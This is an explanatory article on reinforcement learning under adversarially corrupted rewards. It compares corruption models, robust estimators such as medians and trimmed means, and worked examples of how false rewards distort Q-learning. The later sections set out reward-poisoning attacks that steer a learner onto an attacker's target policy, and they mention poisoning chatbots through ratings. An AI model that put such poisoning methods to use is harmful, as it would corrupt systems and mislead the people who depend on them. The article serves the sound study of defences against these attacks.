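# Reinforcement learning from adversarially corrupted rewards: bounded and unbounded corruption

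## Learning from rewards, and how one false reward moves an average

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, advertising systems and chatbots. After each decision, the program receives a number called a reward, and over many decisions it comes to favour the choices that have earned high rewards. Anyone who can alter the rewards can therefore alter what the program learns without touching its code. Researchers who study adversarially corrupted rewards ask how much damage such a person can do and how a designer can limit it. Much of the answer depends on whether a false reward must stay within a known range or can be any number, and the arithmetic of averages shows why.

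### States, actions and values

A news site might use a program to recommend articles. Whenever a visitor finishes a page, the program has some information, such as the topic of the page and what the visitor read before it. This information is the state, and the article the program shows next is its action. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise, and either way a new state follows. One whole visit is an episode. Real visits vary in length, but in much of the theory every episode has the same number of steps, H, and a run of learning consists of T episodes. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. In the usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

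The learner needs a policy that earns a high total reward over the whole episode, which can mean passing up the best immediate reward. Suppose a visitor has just finished a long science report and will see two more recommendations. A celebrity quiz would get a click with probability 0.6, but people who take the quiz lose interest, so the last recommendation would then earn only 0.1 on average. Another science report would get a click with probability 0.4, and the last recommendation would then earn 0.5 on average.

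To compare the two, the designer chooses how much later rewards count by setting a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, the quiz is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.69 and the report 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.85, so the report is better. With γ = 0, only the immediate click counts, so the quiz is better. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now. One can also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at each step.

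The figures 0.69 and 0.85 are examples of the value function Q(s,a). It gives the expected discounted sum of rewards for a learner that takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on:

Q(s,a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for action a, r₁ is the reward one step later, and E is the average over the randomness in the environment and the policy. A learner that had Q for the best policy would only need to choose the action with the highest value in each state.

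The literature uses two conventions for adding up rewards. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) sums the rewards of an H-step episode without discounting. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the value of a policy lies between 0 and H. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lets the interaction continue indefinitely and discounts rewards by a factor γ per step. If expected rewards lie between 0 and 1, their discounted sum is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99, so 1/(1 − γ) corresponds roughly to H.

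A bandit is the special case with only one state. Every visitor to the news site sees the same front page, the program chooses one headline to put at the top, and its choice has no effect on the next visitor. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, which is also why the actions are called arms. A contextual bandit is between a bandit and the general problem, because the state varies but the learner's actions do not influence it. In Murphy's example of an advertising system, the state describes the web page a user is viewing, the action is the advertisement, and the reward is a click. Bandits are convenient for studying false rewards in isolation because they leave out the hard part of the general problem, which is learning which state each action leads to.

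### Two ways to score a learner

A clean reward is the one the environment produced, and a corrupted reward is an altered one that the learner receives in its place. Regret is the clean reward lost over a run compared with always following the best policy. If V* is the value of the best policy and Vₜ is the value of the policy the learner follows in episode t, the regret after T episodes is the sum of V* − Vₜ over all of them. The optimality gap is V* minus the value of the policy the learner returns at the end.

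Suppose the front page has two possible headlines, one with a click rate of 0.5 and one with 0.4. A program that shows each to 5,000 visitors and then settles on the better one has a regret of 500 clicks and an optimality gap of zero. Whether those 500 clicks matter depends on the application. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008), which calls the optimality gap simple regret, contrasts two kinds of trial. In a trial for a severe disease, the patients in the trial are the people who need the cure, so every wrong treatment counts and regret is the right measure. A cosmetics company that tests several formulas for a cream before selling one cares how good the chosen cream is, and loses almost nothing by trying a poor formula along the way. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) gives the same reason for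 ignoring regret wherever a fixed experimental period comes before deployment.

To keep regret low, a learner must soon stop trying actions that look inferior, so it learns little about them. Bubeck and colleagues proved that the smaller the regret a bandit method guarantees, the larger the optimality gap it must sometimes leave. Low regret can still keep the expected gap small. If the learner picks its final action at random, in proportion to how often it tried each one, its expected gap equals its expected regret divided by the number of rounds.

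The amount of corruption also affects which measure is more useful. Suppose an adversary corrupts a fixed share of all episodes and can thereby keep the learner 0.02 short of the best policy forever. The regret is then 0.02T, which grows linearly whatever the learner does. A regret bound is informative mainly when it grows more slowly than T, because only then does the average loss per episode shrink to zero. Zhang and colleagues study an adversary that corrupts a fixed share of episodes, so they judge a method by the policy it returns. Lykouris and colleagues want good performance when few episodes are corrupted, and use regret.

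Their definition differs slightly from the one above because it scores a corrupted episode by the rules the adversary imposed on it. With rewards between 0 and 1, this changes the total by at most H per corrupted episode. If false rewards can be arbitrarily large, the change has no limit, and a total that included them would mostly reflect the values the adversary chose. Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018), in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, reject cumulative regret as a goal for that setting and require only that the learner find a good arm.

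### A thousand rewards, ten of them false

A learner does not know the click rates in the examples above, so it has to estimate them, nearly always with some kind of average. Lykouris and colleagues estimate the reward of an action in a state by taking the simple average of the rewards observed there. A learner can also estimate the value Q(s,a) by starting with action a in state s many times and averaging the discounted totals that follow.

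Many programs keep a running estimate instead of a list. After each episode, they move the estimate a small fraction of the way towards the total just observed. If that fraction is 1/n at the nth observation, the estimate equals the ordinary average. If it stays at 0.01, a single observed total of −10,000 lowers an estimate of 0.5 to about −99.5. A false reward also affects the totals credited to earlier actions. With γ = 0.99, a reward of −10,000 that arrives 15 steps after an action lowers that action's total by about 8,600, and it lowers the totals of all the actions in between as well.

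Suppose the learner has collected 1,000 clean rewards for one action, with a mean of 0.5, so they add up to 500. An adversary then changes 10 of them.

If every altered value must lie between 0 and 1, the most the adversary can do is turn ten 1s into 0s, or ten 0s into 1s. This changes the sum by at most 10 and the average by at most 0.01, so the average stays between 0.49 and 0.51. That can reverse the order of two actions whose means are almost equal, but it cannot make an action with a mean of 0.5 look worse than one with an untouched mean of 0.4.

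If an altered value can be −10,000, ten of them lower the sum by about 100,000 and the average to about −99.5, a move of about 100. Changing a single reward to −200 is enough to lower the average to about 0.3, below the rival action's 0.4, even with the other 999 rewards unaltered.

In general, the average can move by at most the corrupted fraction, ε, times the width of the range of possible values. Here that is 0.01 × 1. Altschuler and colleagues point out that the range can be too wide to help. Academic salaries, for example, might lie anywhere between zero and a million dollars. False answers from a tenth of the people in a survey could then shift the mean by roughly 100,000 dollars, which may be more than the difference between departments that the survey was meant to find.

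Collecting more data limits the damage only if the rewards are bounded and the adversary can alter a fixed number of them. If all values lie between 0 and 1, altering ten among a million moves the average by at most 0.00001. If the adversary can instead alter one per cent of the rewards, the limit is 0.01 however many rewards there are. If the altered values can be any number, more data gives no protection, because the adversary can choose a value large enough to offset the larger sample.

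A reward of −10,000 is easy to spot among a thousand rewards, but an extreme value in a small sample can escape detection. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives an example in which five measurements of a length are 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28, with a mean of 6.29. If the fourth is recorded as 63.1, the mean jumps to 17.65. A common rule flags any value more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. But the error also raises the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41, so 63.1 is only 1.79 standard deviations away and passes. In a sample of five, no value can be more than 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, so this rule can't detect a false reward when a learner has tried an action only five times.

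### The median and the breakdown point

A few false values barely change the median, the middle value of the sorted data. In the length example, it is 6.28 both before and after the recording error. For the thousand rewards, suppose the site now rewards its program with the share of the article a visitor reads, and the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If an adversary replaces the ten highest with −10,000, the middle of the sorted list shifts by ten places. Neighbouring values are 0.001 apart, so the median falls from 0.50 to 0.49. It would also be 0.49 if the adversary had written −10 billion, because a false value's distance from the middle doesn't affect the median.

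Statisticians describe this difference with the breakdown point, the corrupted fraction above which an estimator's error can become arbitrarily large. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) credits the idea to Frank Hampel in 1968 and its finite-sample version to David Donoho and Peter Huber in 1983. For the mean of n values, one bad value is enough, a fraction of 1/n, so the breakdown point approaches zero as n grows. For the median it is one half. Rousseeuw and Hubert note that no sensible estimator can do better, because the clean data must be in the majority.

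*Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* (2025) notes that there is no breakdown point when the distance between any two values is bounded, because the estimate cannot be moved arbitrarily far. So if all rewards, including false ones, must lie between 0 and 1, the mean's breakdown point of zero is not a reason to avoid using the mean.

The median is not a ready substitute for the mean. A few false values barely move it only if the clean values lie close together around the middle, as salaries tend to and clicks do not. If 505 of 1,000 recommendations are clicked, the median is 1, and an adversary who erases ten of the clicks changes it to 0. Even with honest data the median would be useless here, because the learner needs the expected reward, which is a mean, and headlines with click rates of 0.1 and 0.4 both have a median of 0.

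Clipping and trimming are two simple ways to make an average less sensitive to extreme values while still aiming to estimate the mean. Clipping replaces any value outside a range fixed in advance with the nearest end of that range. A trimmed mean uses limits learned from the data. The classical version, which Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025) analyse in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, discards the k smallest and k largest values and averages the rest; k = 0 gives the ordinary mean, and the largest possible k gives a median. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, study a variant closer to clipping, which moves extreme values to the cut-offs instead of discarding them. It computes the cut-offs from one half of the data and applies them to the other half.

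For the thousand evenly spread rewards, with the ten highest altered, the estimates come out as follows.

| Estimate | Clean data | Ten values changed to 0 | Ten values changed to −10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.49 | −99.5 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Mean after clipping to [0,1] | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Trimmed mean, ten values off each end | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Clipping is the simplest repair and works as well as the others here, but only because the designer already knew that uncorrupted rewards lie between 0 and 1. When the range is unknown, choosing a clipping threshold is a separate problem.

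### Where false rewards come from

Some corruption is deliberate, such as the click fraud in online advertising that Lykouris and colleagues mention. Zhang and colleagues describe how a small number of fake clicks, reviews or comments can lift a product above its proper place in a recommender's ranking. They also cite the chatbot that a small group of Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks. Malicious raters could do similar harm to a system that learns from people's scores for its answers. Corruption can also be accidental. Altschuler and colleagues give the examples of errors in measuring or recording medical results, and software bugs that distort users' responses to a new feature. A faulty sensor on a robot could also corrupt rewards by accident. A defence that works against an adversary also works against accidents that alter no more of the data.

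The format in which a system records rewards often determines how much harm one false reward can do. A click log holds only 0s and 1s, and a five-star rating cannot go below one star, so a fraudster who wants a large effect needs many false entries. A sensor reading or a sum of money may have no such limits. Uncorrupted rewards can also be extreme. Zhang and colleagues allow them to be any size, and assume only that their mean lies between 0 and 1 and that their variance is at most σ².

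## Stating what the adversary may do

Researchers often classify reward corruption as bounded or unbounded. "Bounded" can refer to the size of one false reward, the sum of all the alterations, or the number of episodes an adversary may corrupt, and a limit on one need not limit the others. A full definition must also specify whether the adversary acts before or after the learner, and who or what decides which rewards become false. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether a proof that a learner withstands "1% corruption" applies to a real threat.

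### What the limit counts

Lykouris and colleagues measure corruption by C, the number of episodes the adversary corrupts. The adversary decides before each episode whether to corrupt it. In a corrupted episode, it may change the rewards and transition probabilities at all H steps. An episode with one slightly wrong reward therefore adds as much to C as one in which every reward and transition probability is wrong.

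Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, measure size instead. The reward corruption in episode t is

cₜʳ = Σₕ maxₛ,ₐ |Rₜ(s,a,h) − R*(s,a)|

R* is the clean reward function, Rₜ is the reward function in force during episode t, and the maximum is over all states and actions. At the first step it is over actions only, because every episode starts in the same state. A matching sum, cₜᵖ, uses transition probabilities in place of rewards and adds up the absolute changes over all possible next states. The totals over a run are Cʳ for rewards and Cᵖ for transitions. Chen and colleagues keep the two totals separate because false transitions cause most of the difficulty.

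If an adversary lowers every reward in a three-step visit to the news site by 0.01, the visit adds 1 to the episode count and 0.03 to Cʳ. If the adversary also moves 0.1 of probability from one next state to another at one step, the visit adds 0.2 to Cᵖ.

In a bandit there are no transitions to corrupt, and the definition is shorter. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, let the learner observe the clean reward plus noise plus an alteration cₜ, and require

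Σₜ |cₜ| ≤ C

This sum includes only the alterations to rewards that the learner received. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) bounds a different sum, Σₜ maxₐ |cₜ(a)| ≤ C, which adds up the largest alteration in each round over all available actions, including those the learner did not choose. For example, if the site shows headline B in 1% of 10,000 rounds and an adversary alters B's reward by 1 in every round, the sum over received rewards is about 100 and the sum of maxima is 10,000. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2022) notes that the sum over received rewards never exceeds the sum of maxima.

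*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) mentions another measure from earlier work, the square root of T times the sum of the squared maxima. If an adversary shifts all 10,000 rewards by 0.01, this measure and the plain sum both equal 100. If the adversary changes a single reward by 1, this measure is still 100, but the plain sum is 1. Readers therefore need to know which formula defines C to interpret its value.

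### How large one altered reward may be

Lykouris and colleagues keep all rewards between 0 and 1. Di and Gu require the corruption to satisfy |cₜ| ≤ 1, which they say is only for convenience. Their clean observations lie between −2 and 2, so a learner could clip every observation to that range, and corruption could then change the clipped value by at most 4.

A definition may call corrupted rewards "arbitrary" even when the proof needs them to be bounded. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) lets an adversary choose at most C rounds in advance and set the rewards in those rounds arbitrarily. The proof assumes that each corrupted round adds at most 1 to the squared error of a prediction between 0 and 1. That holds only if the false rewards also lie between 0 and 1, since a false reward of 10 could add 100.

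Zhang and colleagues set no limit on the size of each corruption. Their adversary knows the environment and the learning algorithm and has seen the whole history. At every step it observes the state, the action, the clean reward and the next state, and it may replace the reward with any real number and the next state with any other state. The only constraint is that, if learning ends after T episodes, the adversary has interfered in at most εT of them, though it may attack every step within those episodes.

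### Whether the allowance grows with the run

A definition in terms of C does not limit C relative to T, but the guarantees built on it usually require C to be much smaller than T. Zhang and colleagues note that the regret guarantee of Lykouris and colleagues becomes vacuous once C reaches the order of √T, which is 100 for 10,000 episodes (1% of the run) and 1,000 for a million (0.1%). If bots make up 1% of the site's visitors at any scale, they corrupt 10,000 of a million episodes, which is ten times √T, so the guarantee is vacuous.

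A budget is a good model for an attacker with limited means, such as someone who has bought 500 accounts that a site will block after one use. A corruption fraction is a good model for an attacker whose share of the traffic stays constant, or for a sensor that fails at a steady rate.

Two definitions with the same ε can still differ in when they allow corruption. Zhang and colleagues limit only the total, so an adversary allowed to corrupt 1% of 10,000 episodes may corrupt the first 100, leaving the learner with no clean data until episode 101. Lykouris and colleagues also allow this timing, and warn that it can do lasting damage to standard algorithms, which do most of their exploring early. In *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, Maity and Mitra (2024) set a stricter limit for Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of Q(s,a) for the best policy. At every time t, the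 adversary may have corrupted at most a fraction ε of the first t iterations, so with ε = 1% the first 99 iterations must be clean.

The meaning of a corruption fraction also depends on whether it counts steps or episodes. If each step of a ten-step episode has an independent 1% chance of corruption, about 9.6% of episodes contain at least one corrupted reward. A method that tolerates corruption in 1% of episodes may therefore fail when 1% of steps are corrupted.

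### Whether the adversary sees the action first

A weak adversary must fix the corruption for every action before the learner draws one, while a strong adversary chooses the corruption after seeing the action. Lykouris and colleagues assume a weak adversary that knows the full history and the learner's policy, including the probability of each action, but not the action the learner is about to draw. Chen and colleagues analyse both kinds, calling the weak adversary "non-cheated" and the strong one "cheated". Di and Gu, and Zhang and colleagues, assume strong adversaries that also see the clean reward.

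The difference is greatest for actions that the learner seldom takes. Suppose again that the site shows headline B with probability 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds, and that the adversary can alter 100 rewards by 1 each. A strong adversary waits for B to appear and falsifies its reward each time, so its 100 alterations corrupt nearly all the learner's data on B. A weak adversary has to pick its 100 rounds without seeing which headline the site shows, so B will appear in about one of them.

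Di and Gu describe how some bandit algorithms make this worse. These algorithms divide each observed reward by the probability with which the learner chose the action, so that rare actions get their proper weight. A click on B then counts as 100, whether it is real or false. Against a weak adversary, this multiplication does no harm on average, because the learner chooses B in only one round out of 100. A strong adversary can wait until the learner chooses B before corrupting a reward, so every false click it adds counts as 100.

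A guarantee against a strong adversary also covers a weak one with the same limit, but the reverse does not hold. A guarantee for the weak model may therefore not cover click fraud, a standard motivation for that model that Lykouris and colleagues mention in their introduction. A click bot normally loads the page and can see which advertisement is on it before deciding whether to click. Someone who tampered with a price feed overnight, without knowing what the learner would do the next day, would fit the weak model better.

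### Whether the adversary chooses which rewards to corrupt

In Huber contamination, chance decides which observations become false and the adversary decides only what to put there. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, write the reward that the learner receives at time t as

yₜ = (1 − Yₜ)rₜ + Yₜzₜ

where rₜ is the clean reward and zₜ the false one. Yₜ is 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise, independently of everything else. The adversary may choose zₜ in the light of the history, the time, the state and the action, and it can be any real number. The number of corrupted rewards is itself random. With ε = 1% and 10,000 rewards, it averages 100 and will usually fall between 80 and 120, but as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes, the model sets no cap on it.

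In strong contamination, the adversary sees the data, then chooses which ε fraction to replace and what to replace it with. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) describes an intermediate, oblivious adversary, who may plan all the replacements together but must do so before seeing the sample.

*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) attributes the gap between the extremes to the fact that a Huber adversary can only add points, whereas a strong contamination adversary can also remove them. Suppose a headline earned 20 clicks in 1,000 displays, a rate of 2%, and ε is 1%. Under strong contamination, the adversary chooses which ten displays to corrupt, so it can erase ten of the 20 clicks and halve the rate to 1%. Under Huber contamination, about ten displays are selected at random, and on average only 0.2 of them had a click to erase, so the rate falls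 to 1.98%. Adding false clicks to the ten displays raises the rate to about 3% in either model.

The names are easy to confuse. A "strong adversary" sees the action, while in "strong contamination" the adversary inspects the data and chooses which parts to corrupt. Usage also varies between papers. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses "Huber's contamination model" for arbitrary corruption of a small part of a dataset, but its adversary may inspect all N records and replace any εN of them, which is strong contamination.

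### Concentration on rare states

An adversary who chooses which observations to corrupt can concentrate all the corruption on one state–action pair. Suppose a learner has 10,000 observations spread over 50 state–action pairs. The least-sampled pair has at most 200 of them, so an adversary who can corrupt 100 observations, or 1% of the total, can falsify at least half of that pair's data.

The offline paper by Zhang and colleagues uses this to derive a limit that no algorithm can beat. With S states and A actions, the least-sampled state-action pair holds at most 1/(SA) of the data, so the local corruption fraction can reach SAε, which is 0.5 here. Suppose the learner's records for that pair average 0.8, and another pair has a reliable average of 0.55. The 0.8 may be genuine, or the clean average may have been 0.3, with 60 rewards of 1 among 200, before the adversary turned 100 of the 0s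 into 1s. The records look the same in both cases, so whichever pair the learner prefers, it loses 0.25 per step in one of the two cases. Over H steps the loss is SAHε/2.

All the rewards in this example are 0 or 1, so clipping would change nothing. The argument also works for an adversary who can't read the data but knows which pair the learner will sample least. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) gives a version for a summed budget, in which positive rewards are so scarce at the least-visited pair that erasing all of them uses little of the budget.

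This attack is impossible under Huber contamination, because the adversary chooses the corrupted values but not which observations they replace. Those are picked at random, so among 200 observations of a rare pair, about two are corrupted. The error bound that Maity and Mitra proved in 2025 still grew as the least-visited pair became rarer, which suggested that rare states were a weakness under Huber contamination too. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, removed that dependence with a method that updates its estimates once per large batch of data. The weakness had come from the earlier method and its analysis.

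The adversary in their 2024 paper chooses which state–action pairs' rewards to corrupt. It cannot concentrate on a rare pair either, but here the reason is that the learner receives one reward for every pair in each iteration, as it might from a simulator, so all pairs are observed equally often.

Real faults may be random but unevenly spread. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) describes a contamination model for regression in which the chance of corruption may vary with the input, as long as its average stays below ε. If the same rule were applied to states, an average of 1% would allow a rate of 50% in a state that accounts for 2% of the data. A designer who finds that 1% of the rewards across a system are false has therefore not yet shown that Huber contamination describes the faults well.

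### The definitions compared

| Definition | What the limit counts | Size of one altered reward | Limit over the run | Adversary sees the action first? | What decides where corruption falls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | Corrupted episodes | Reward stays in [0,1] | C | No | Adversary |
| Chen and colleagues | Summed size, separately for rewards and transitions | Rewards in an episode total at most H | Cʳ and Cᵖ | Both versions | Adversary |
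| Di and Gu | Summed size of alterations to received rewards | Change of at most 1 | C | Yes | Adversary |
| Zhang and colleagues, online | Corrupted episodes | Any real number | εT | Yes | Adversary |
| Maity and Mitra, 2024 | Corrupted iterations | Any real number | εt at every time t | Every pair's reward is visible | Adversary |
| Maity and Mitra, 2025 | Probability per step | Any real number | εT on average | Yes, when choosing the value | Chance |

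### Converting one limit into another

With T = 10,000 episodes and ε = 1%, an adversary may corrupt 100 episodes. If each episode has one reward and all rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the adversary can change each reward by at most 1, so the summed magnitude C is at most 100. With ten rewards per episode, C could reach 1,000, because the adversary can alter all ten rewards in each corrupted episode.

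If altered values can be as large as 64, C can reach about 6,400. The figure of 64 comes from experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who reversed the sign of the rewards in 1% of episodes and multiplied them by up to 64. At that level of corruption, a regret bound of 2C is about 12,800, which is uninformative because a learner whose clean rewards lie between 0 and 1 can lose at most 10,000 over the whole run.

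If the adversary can change rewards to any value, no finite C bounds the attack. Maity and Mitra replaced some rewards with −10⁸ in their 2026 simulations. A hundred such replacements would bring C to about ten billion, and an adversary could always choose a larger number.

In the reverse case, every reward is shifted slightly, as happens with a badly calibrated sensor. If each of the 10,000 rewards is off by 0.01, C is only 100, but the corrupted fraction is 100%, so methods designed for a small ε do not help. Di and Gu point to a closely related problem, misspecification, in which the rewards deviate a little from the learner's model in every round.

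| Attack on 10,000 rewards | Corrupted rewards | Summed magnitude C |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rewards altered within [0,1] | 1% | At most 100 |
| 100 rewards altered to values of up to 64 | 1% | About 6,400 |
| 100 rewards altered to any number | 1% | No limit |
| Every reward shifted by 0.01 | 100% | 100 |

Attacks with the same C can also differ greatly in their effect. Shifting each of 10,000 rewards by 0.01 gives a total corruption of 100 and moves no action's average by more than 0.01. If a strong adversary instead applies the same total to only the 100 displays of headline B, it can move B's average by 1.

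### Questions for choosing a model

1. What values can the reward channel carry? The answer depends on what the software accepts, which may be wider than the values it normally records. A star rating from a web form is bounded only if the server rejects a 6, and only if an attacker cannot write to the database directly.
2. Does the attacker's reach grow with the system? A fixed stock of accounts or money points to a budget C, and a steady share of users or sensor readings to a fraction ε.
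3. Can the attacker see what the learner did before supplying the reward? Users who rate an answer have usually read it. If the designer does not know, the safer assumption is a strong adversary.
4. Can the attacker choose where to strike? Independent hardware faults come close to Huber contamination. People choose which pages to visit and which products to review.
5. How many observations does the rarest important state–action pair have? If the attacker could supply half of them, those observations alone cannot settle what the action is worth, whatever estimator the designer uses.
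6. Can the attacker alter anything besides the reward? Zhang and colleagues give the example of a hostile chatbot user, who controls both the feedback and the next turn of the conversation. A model of reward corruption alone leaves out half of that attack.
7. Are the other rewards really clean? If a small bias runs through all of them, the designer needs a limit on summed magnitude, possibly alongside a corruption fraction for the gross errors.

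## What corrupted rewards do to an undefended learner

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm treats every reward as genuine. If an adversary alters some of the rewards, a good algorithm will learn to maximize the altered rewards instead of the true ones. The damage depends on how far the false rewards can shift the algorithm's reward averages and on whether the adversary can choose when to interfere.

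### Q-learning solves the wrong problem

Q-learning keeps a table of its running estimates of Q(s,a). When the learner receives a reward r and reaches a new state s′, it updates the entry:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α)Q(s,a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)]

The step size α determines how far the entry moves. The bracket contains the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, according to the current table. The entries stop drifting when they satisfy the Bellman equation:

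Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)]

Here R(s,a) is the mean reward. Only one table satisfies this equation, and it gives the values for the best policy.

In their 2024 paper, Maity and Mitra worked out what happens under Huber contamination, when each reward is false with probability ε. If the false rewards for a pair have mean Z(s,a), the learner observes rewards with mean

R̃(s,a) = (1 − ε)R(s,a) + εZ(s,a)

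With suitably shrinking step sizes, Q-learning converges with probability 1 to the solution of the Bellman equation with R̃ in place of R, so more data brings the table closer to the wrong values. This follows because the learner can't distinguish the corrupted environment from an uncorrupted one that has the same transitions and mean rewards R̃, and Q-learning is known to solve any such environment.

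An example with five states shows how wrong the answer can be. The learner starts in state 1, where going left gives a reward of d and going right gives −d. Either way, it then has a probability p of entering a state with a reward of 1 per step, where it remains with probability p at each further step. Otherwise it moves to a state where the reward is always 0. The left and right sides differ only in the first reward, so the expected discounted future reward after either action is γp/(1 − γp), or about 0.82 with γ = 0.9 and p = 0.5.

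The adversary alters rewards only in state 1. With probability ε, it replaces the reward for going left with −C and the reward for going right with +C. In this example C is the size of one altered reward, not a total over the run. Maity and Mitra set

C = ((2 − ε)d + κ)/ε

where κ is any positive number the attacker likes. For d = 1, ε = 0.01 and κ = 1, C is 299. The mean reward for going left becomes 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 299 = −2.

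| Action in state 1 | Clean mean reward | Mean reward under attack | Clean value | Value learned under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | −2 | 1.82 | −1.18 |
| Right | −1 | 2 | −0.18 | 2.82 |

Both values are wrong by 3, which is 2d + κ, and the learner now prefers to go right. An attacker who wants an error of 1,000 sets κ to 998 and writes rewards of ±99,999. Reducing ε to 0.001 does not prevent the attack, because the attacker can compensate by raising C from 299 to 2,999.

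The learner's loss in clean reward is smaller than the error in its table. It loses 2d = 2 by going right, however large κ is. It starts to prefer going right once C exceeds 99, and larger false rewards worsen its estimates but not its policy. If false rewards had to stay between −1 and 1, the mean for going left could not fall below 0.98 and the mean for going right could not rise above −0.98, so the learner would still go left.

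A large error in the table can leave the ranking of actions intact. In simulations for their 2026 paper, Maity and Mitra ran ordinary Q-learning on a grid with 100 states, 40 actions and γ = 0.5, and replaced as few as 0.1% of the rewards with −10⁶. (They also replaced the same share of next states at random, which matters little beside errors of this size.) By the formula for R̃, the false rewards lower every mean by about 1,000 and every value by about 2,000. With unlimited data, the learner would still rank the best action first, because all actions lose the same amount. But the false rewards also raise the variance of a single observation to about 10⁹, so the learner would need about a billion observations of an action to estimate its mean reward with a standard error of 1. In the five-state example, by contrast, the attack pushes the values of the two actions in opposite directions,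 and no amount of data restores their order.

That example is easy to fix because its clean rewards contain no noise. When ε is below one half, most of the recorded rewards for going left will be exactly 1, so their median is 1. Maity and Mitra (2025) point out that a learner that uses medians in such an environment recovers the true mean rewards exactly. With noisy rewards, exact recovery is impossible, and even Maity and Mitra's repaired version of Q-learning has an unavoidable error of order √ε.

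### Steering a learner onto a chosen policy

A strong adversary who also chooses when to attack can achieve more with less corruption than one limited to Huber contamination. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) study an attacker who sits between the environment and the learner and wants the learner to follow a target policy. They measure the attack by the total size of its alterations.

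When the attacker can report any number as the reward, it leaves the reward unchanged if the learner takes the target action. After any other action, it reports a reward so low that nothing later in the episode could make up for it. Suppose mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, an episode has three steps, and the target action at the first step has a mean reward of 0.4. The target action then earns at least 0.4 on average over the episode, even if both later rewards are 0, while another action might be followed by two rewards of 1. An attacker who wants a safety margin of 0.1 therefore reports 0.4 − 0.1 − 2 = −1.7 for the other action, which then earns at most 0.3 over the episode.

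The attacker does not need to know the mean rewards in advance, because it can estimate them from the clean rewards it intercepts. Using these estimates with cautious bounds raises the total corruption it needs by a factor of only about √(log T).

The attack needs little corruption because the learner is efficient. Under the false rewards, the target policy looks best, and every departure from it appears to lose at least 0.1 in reward. An order-optimal learner, one whose regret on clean data grows at about √T, can therefore depart from the target only about √T/0.1 times. The attacker corrupts rewards only on those departures, so the total corruption also grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors and powers of H. If the target is a poor policy, the learner's regret under the true rewards grows linearly. The share of episodes the attacker must corrupt shrinks to zero as T grows, so an attacker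 limited to a fixed share, however small, can carry out this attack in a long enough run.

### What changes when false rewards must stay in range

Rangi and colleagues found that the same attacker can fail if every altered reward must lie between 0 and 1. Their counterexample has two states, A and B, and episodes of two steps. Staying gives a reward of 0.25 in A and 0.6 in B, and switching states gives a reward of 1. The target policy is to always stay.

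From A, the target policy earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Switching to B and then staying there earns at least 0.6, because the attacker cannot lower the reward for switching below 0. The target policy therefore never looks best. An attacker who could report −1 for switching would reduce the 0.6 to −0.4 and succeed.

This result assumes that the attacker cannot alter the reward of a target action in any state, so it cannot change the 0.6. Rangi and colleagues impose this restriction because a learner under a successful attack takes target actions almost all the time. An attacker who altered those rewards would have to do so in nearly every episode, and the total corruption would grow linearly with T.

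The restriction is broader than this reason requires. If every episode starts in A, a learner that follows the target policy never visits B. An attacker could then also reduce the 0.6 reward to zero, and would have to corrupt rewards only in the rare episodes when the learner strays to B. Switching would earn nothing and staying would earn 0.5, so the attack would succeed with all rewards in range. The counterexample is an obstacle only if a steady share of episodes starts in B, because staying there is then part of the learner's normal behaviour.

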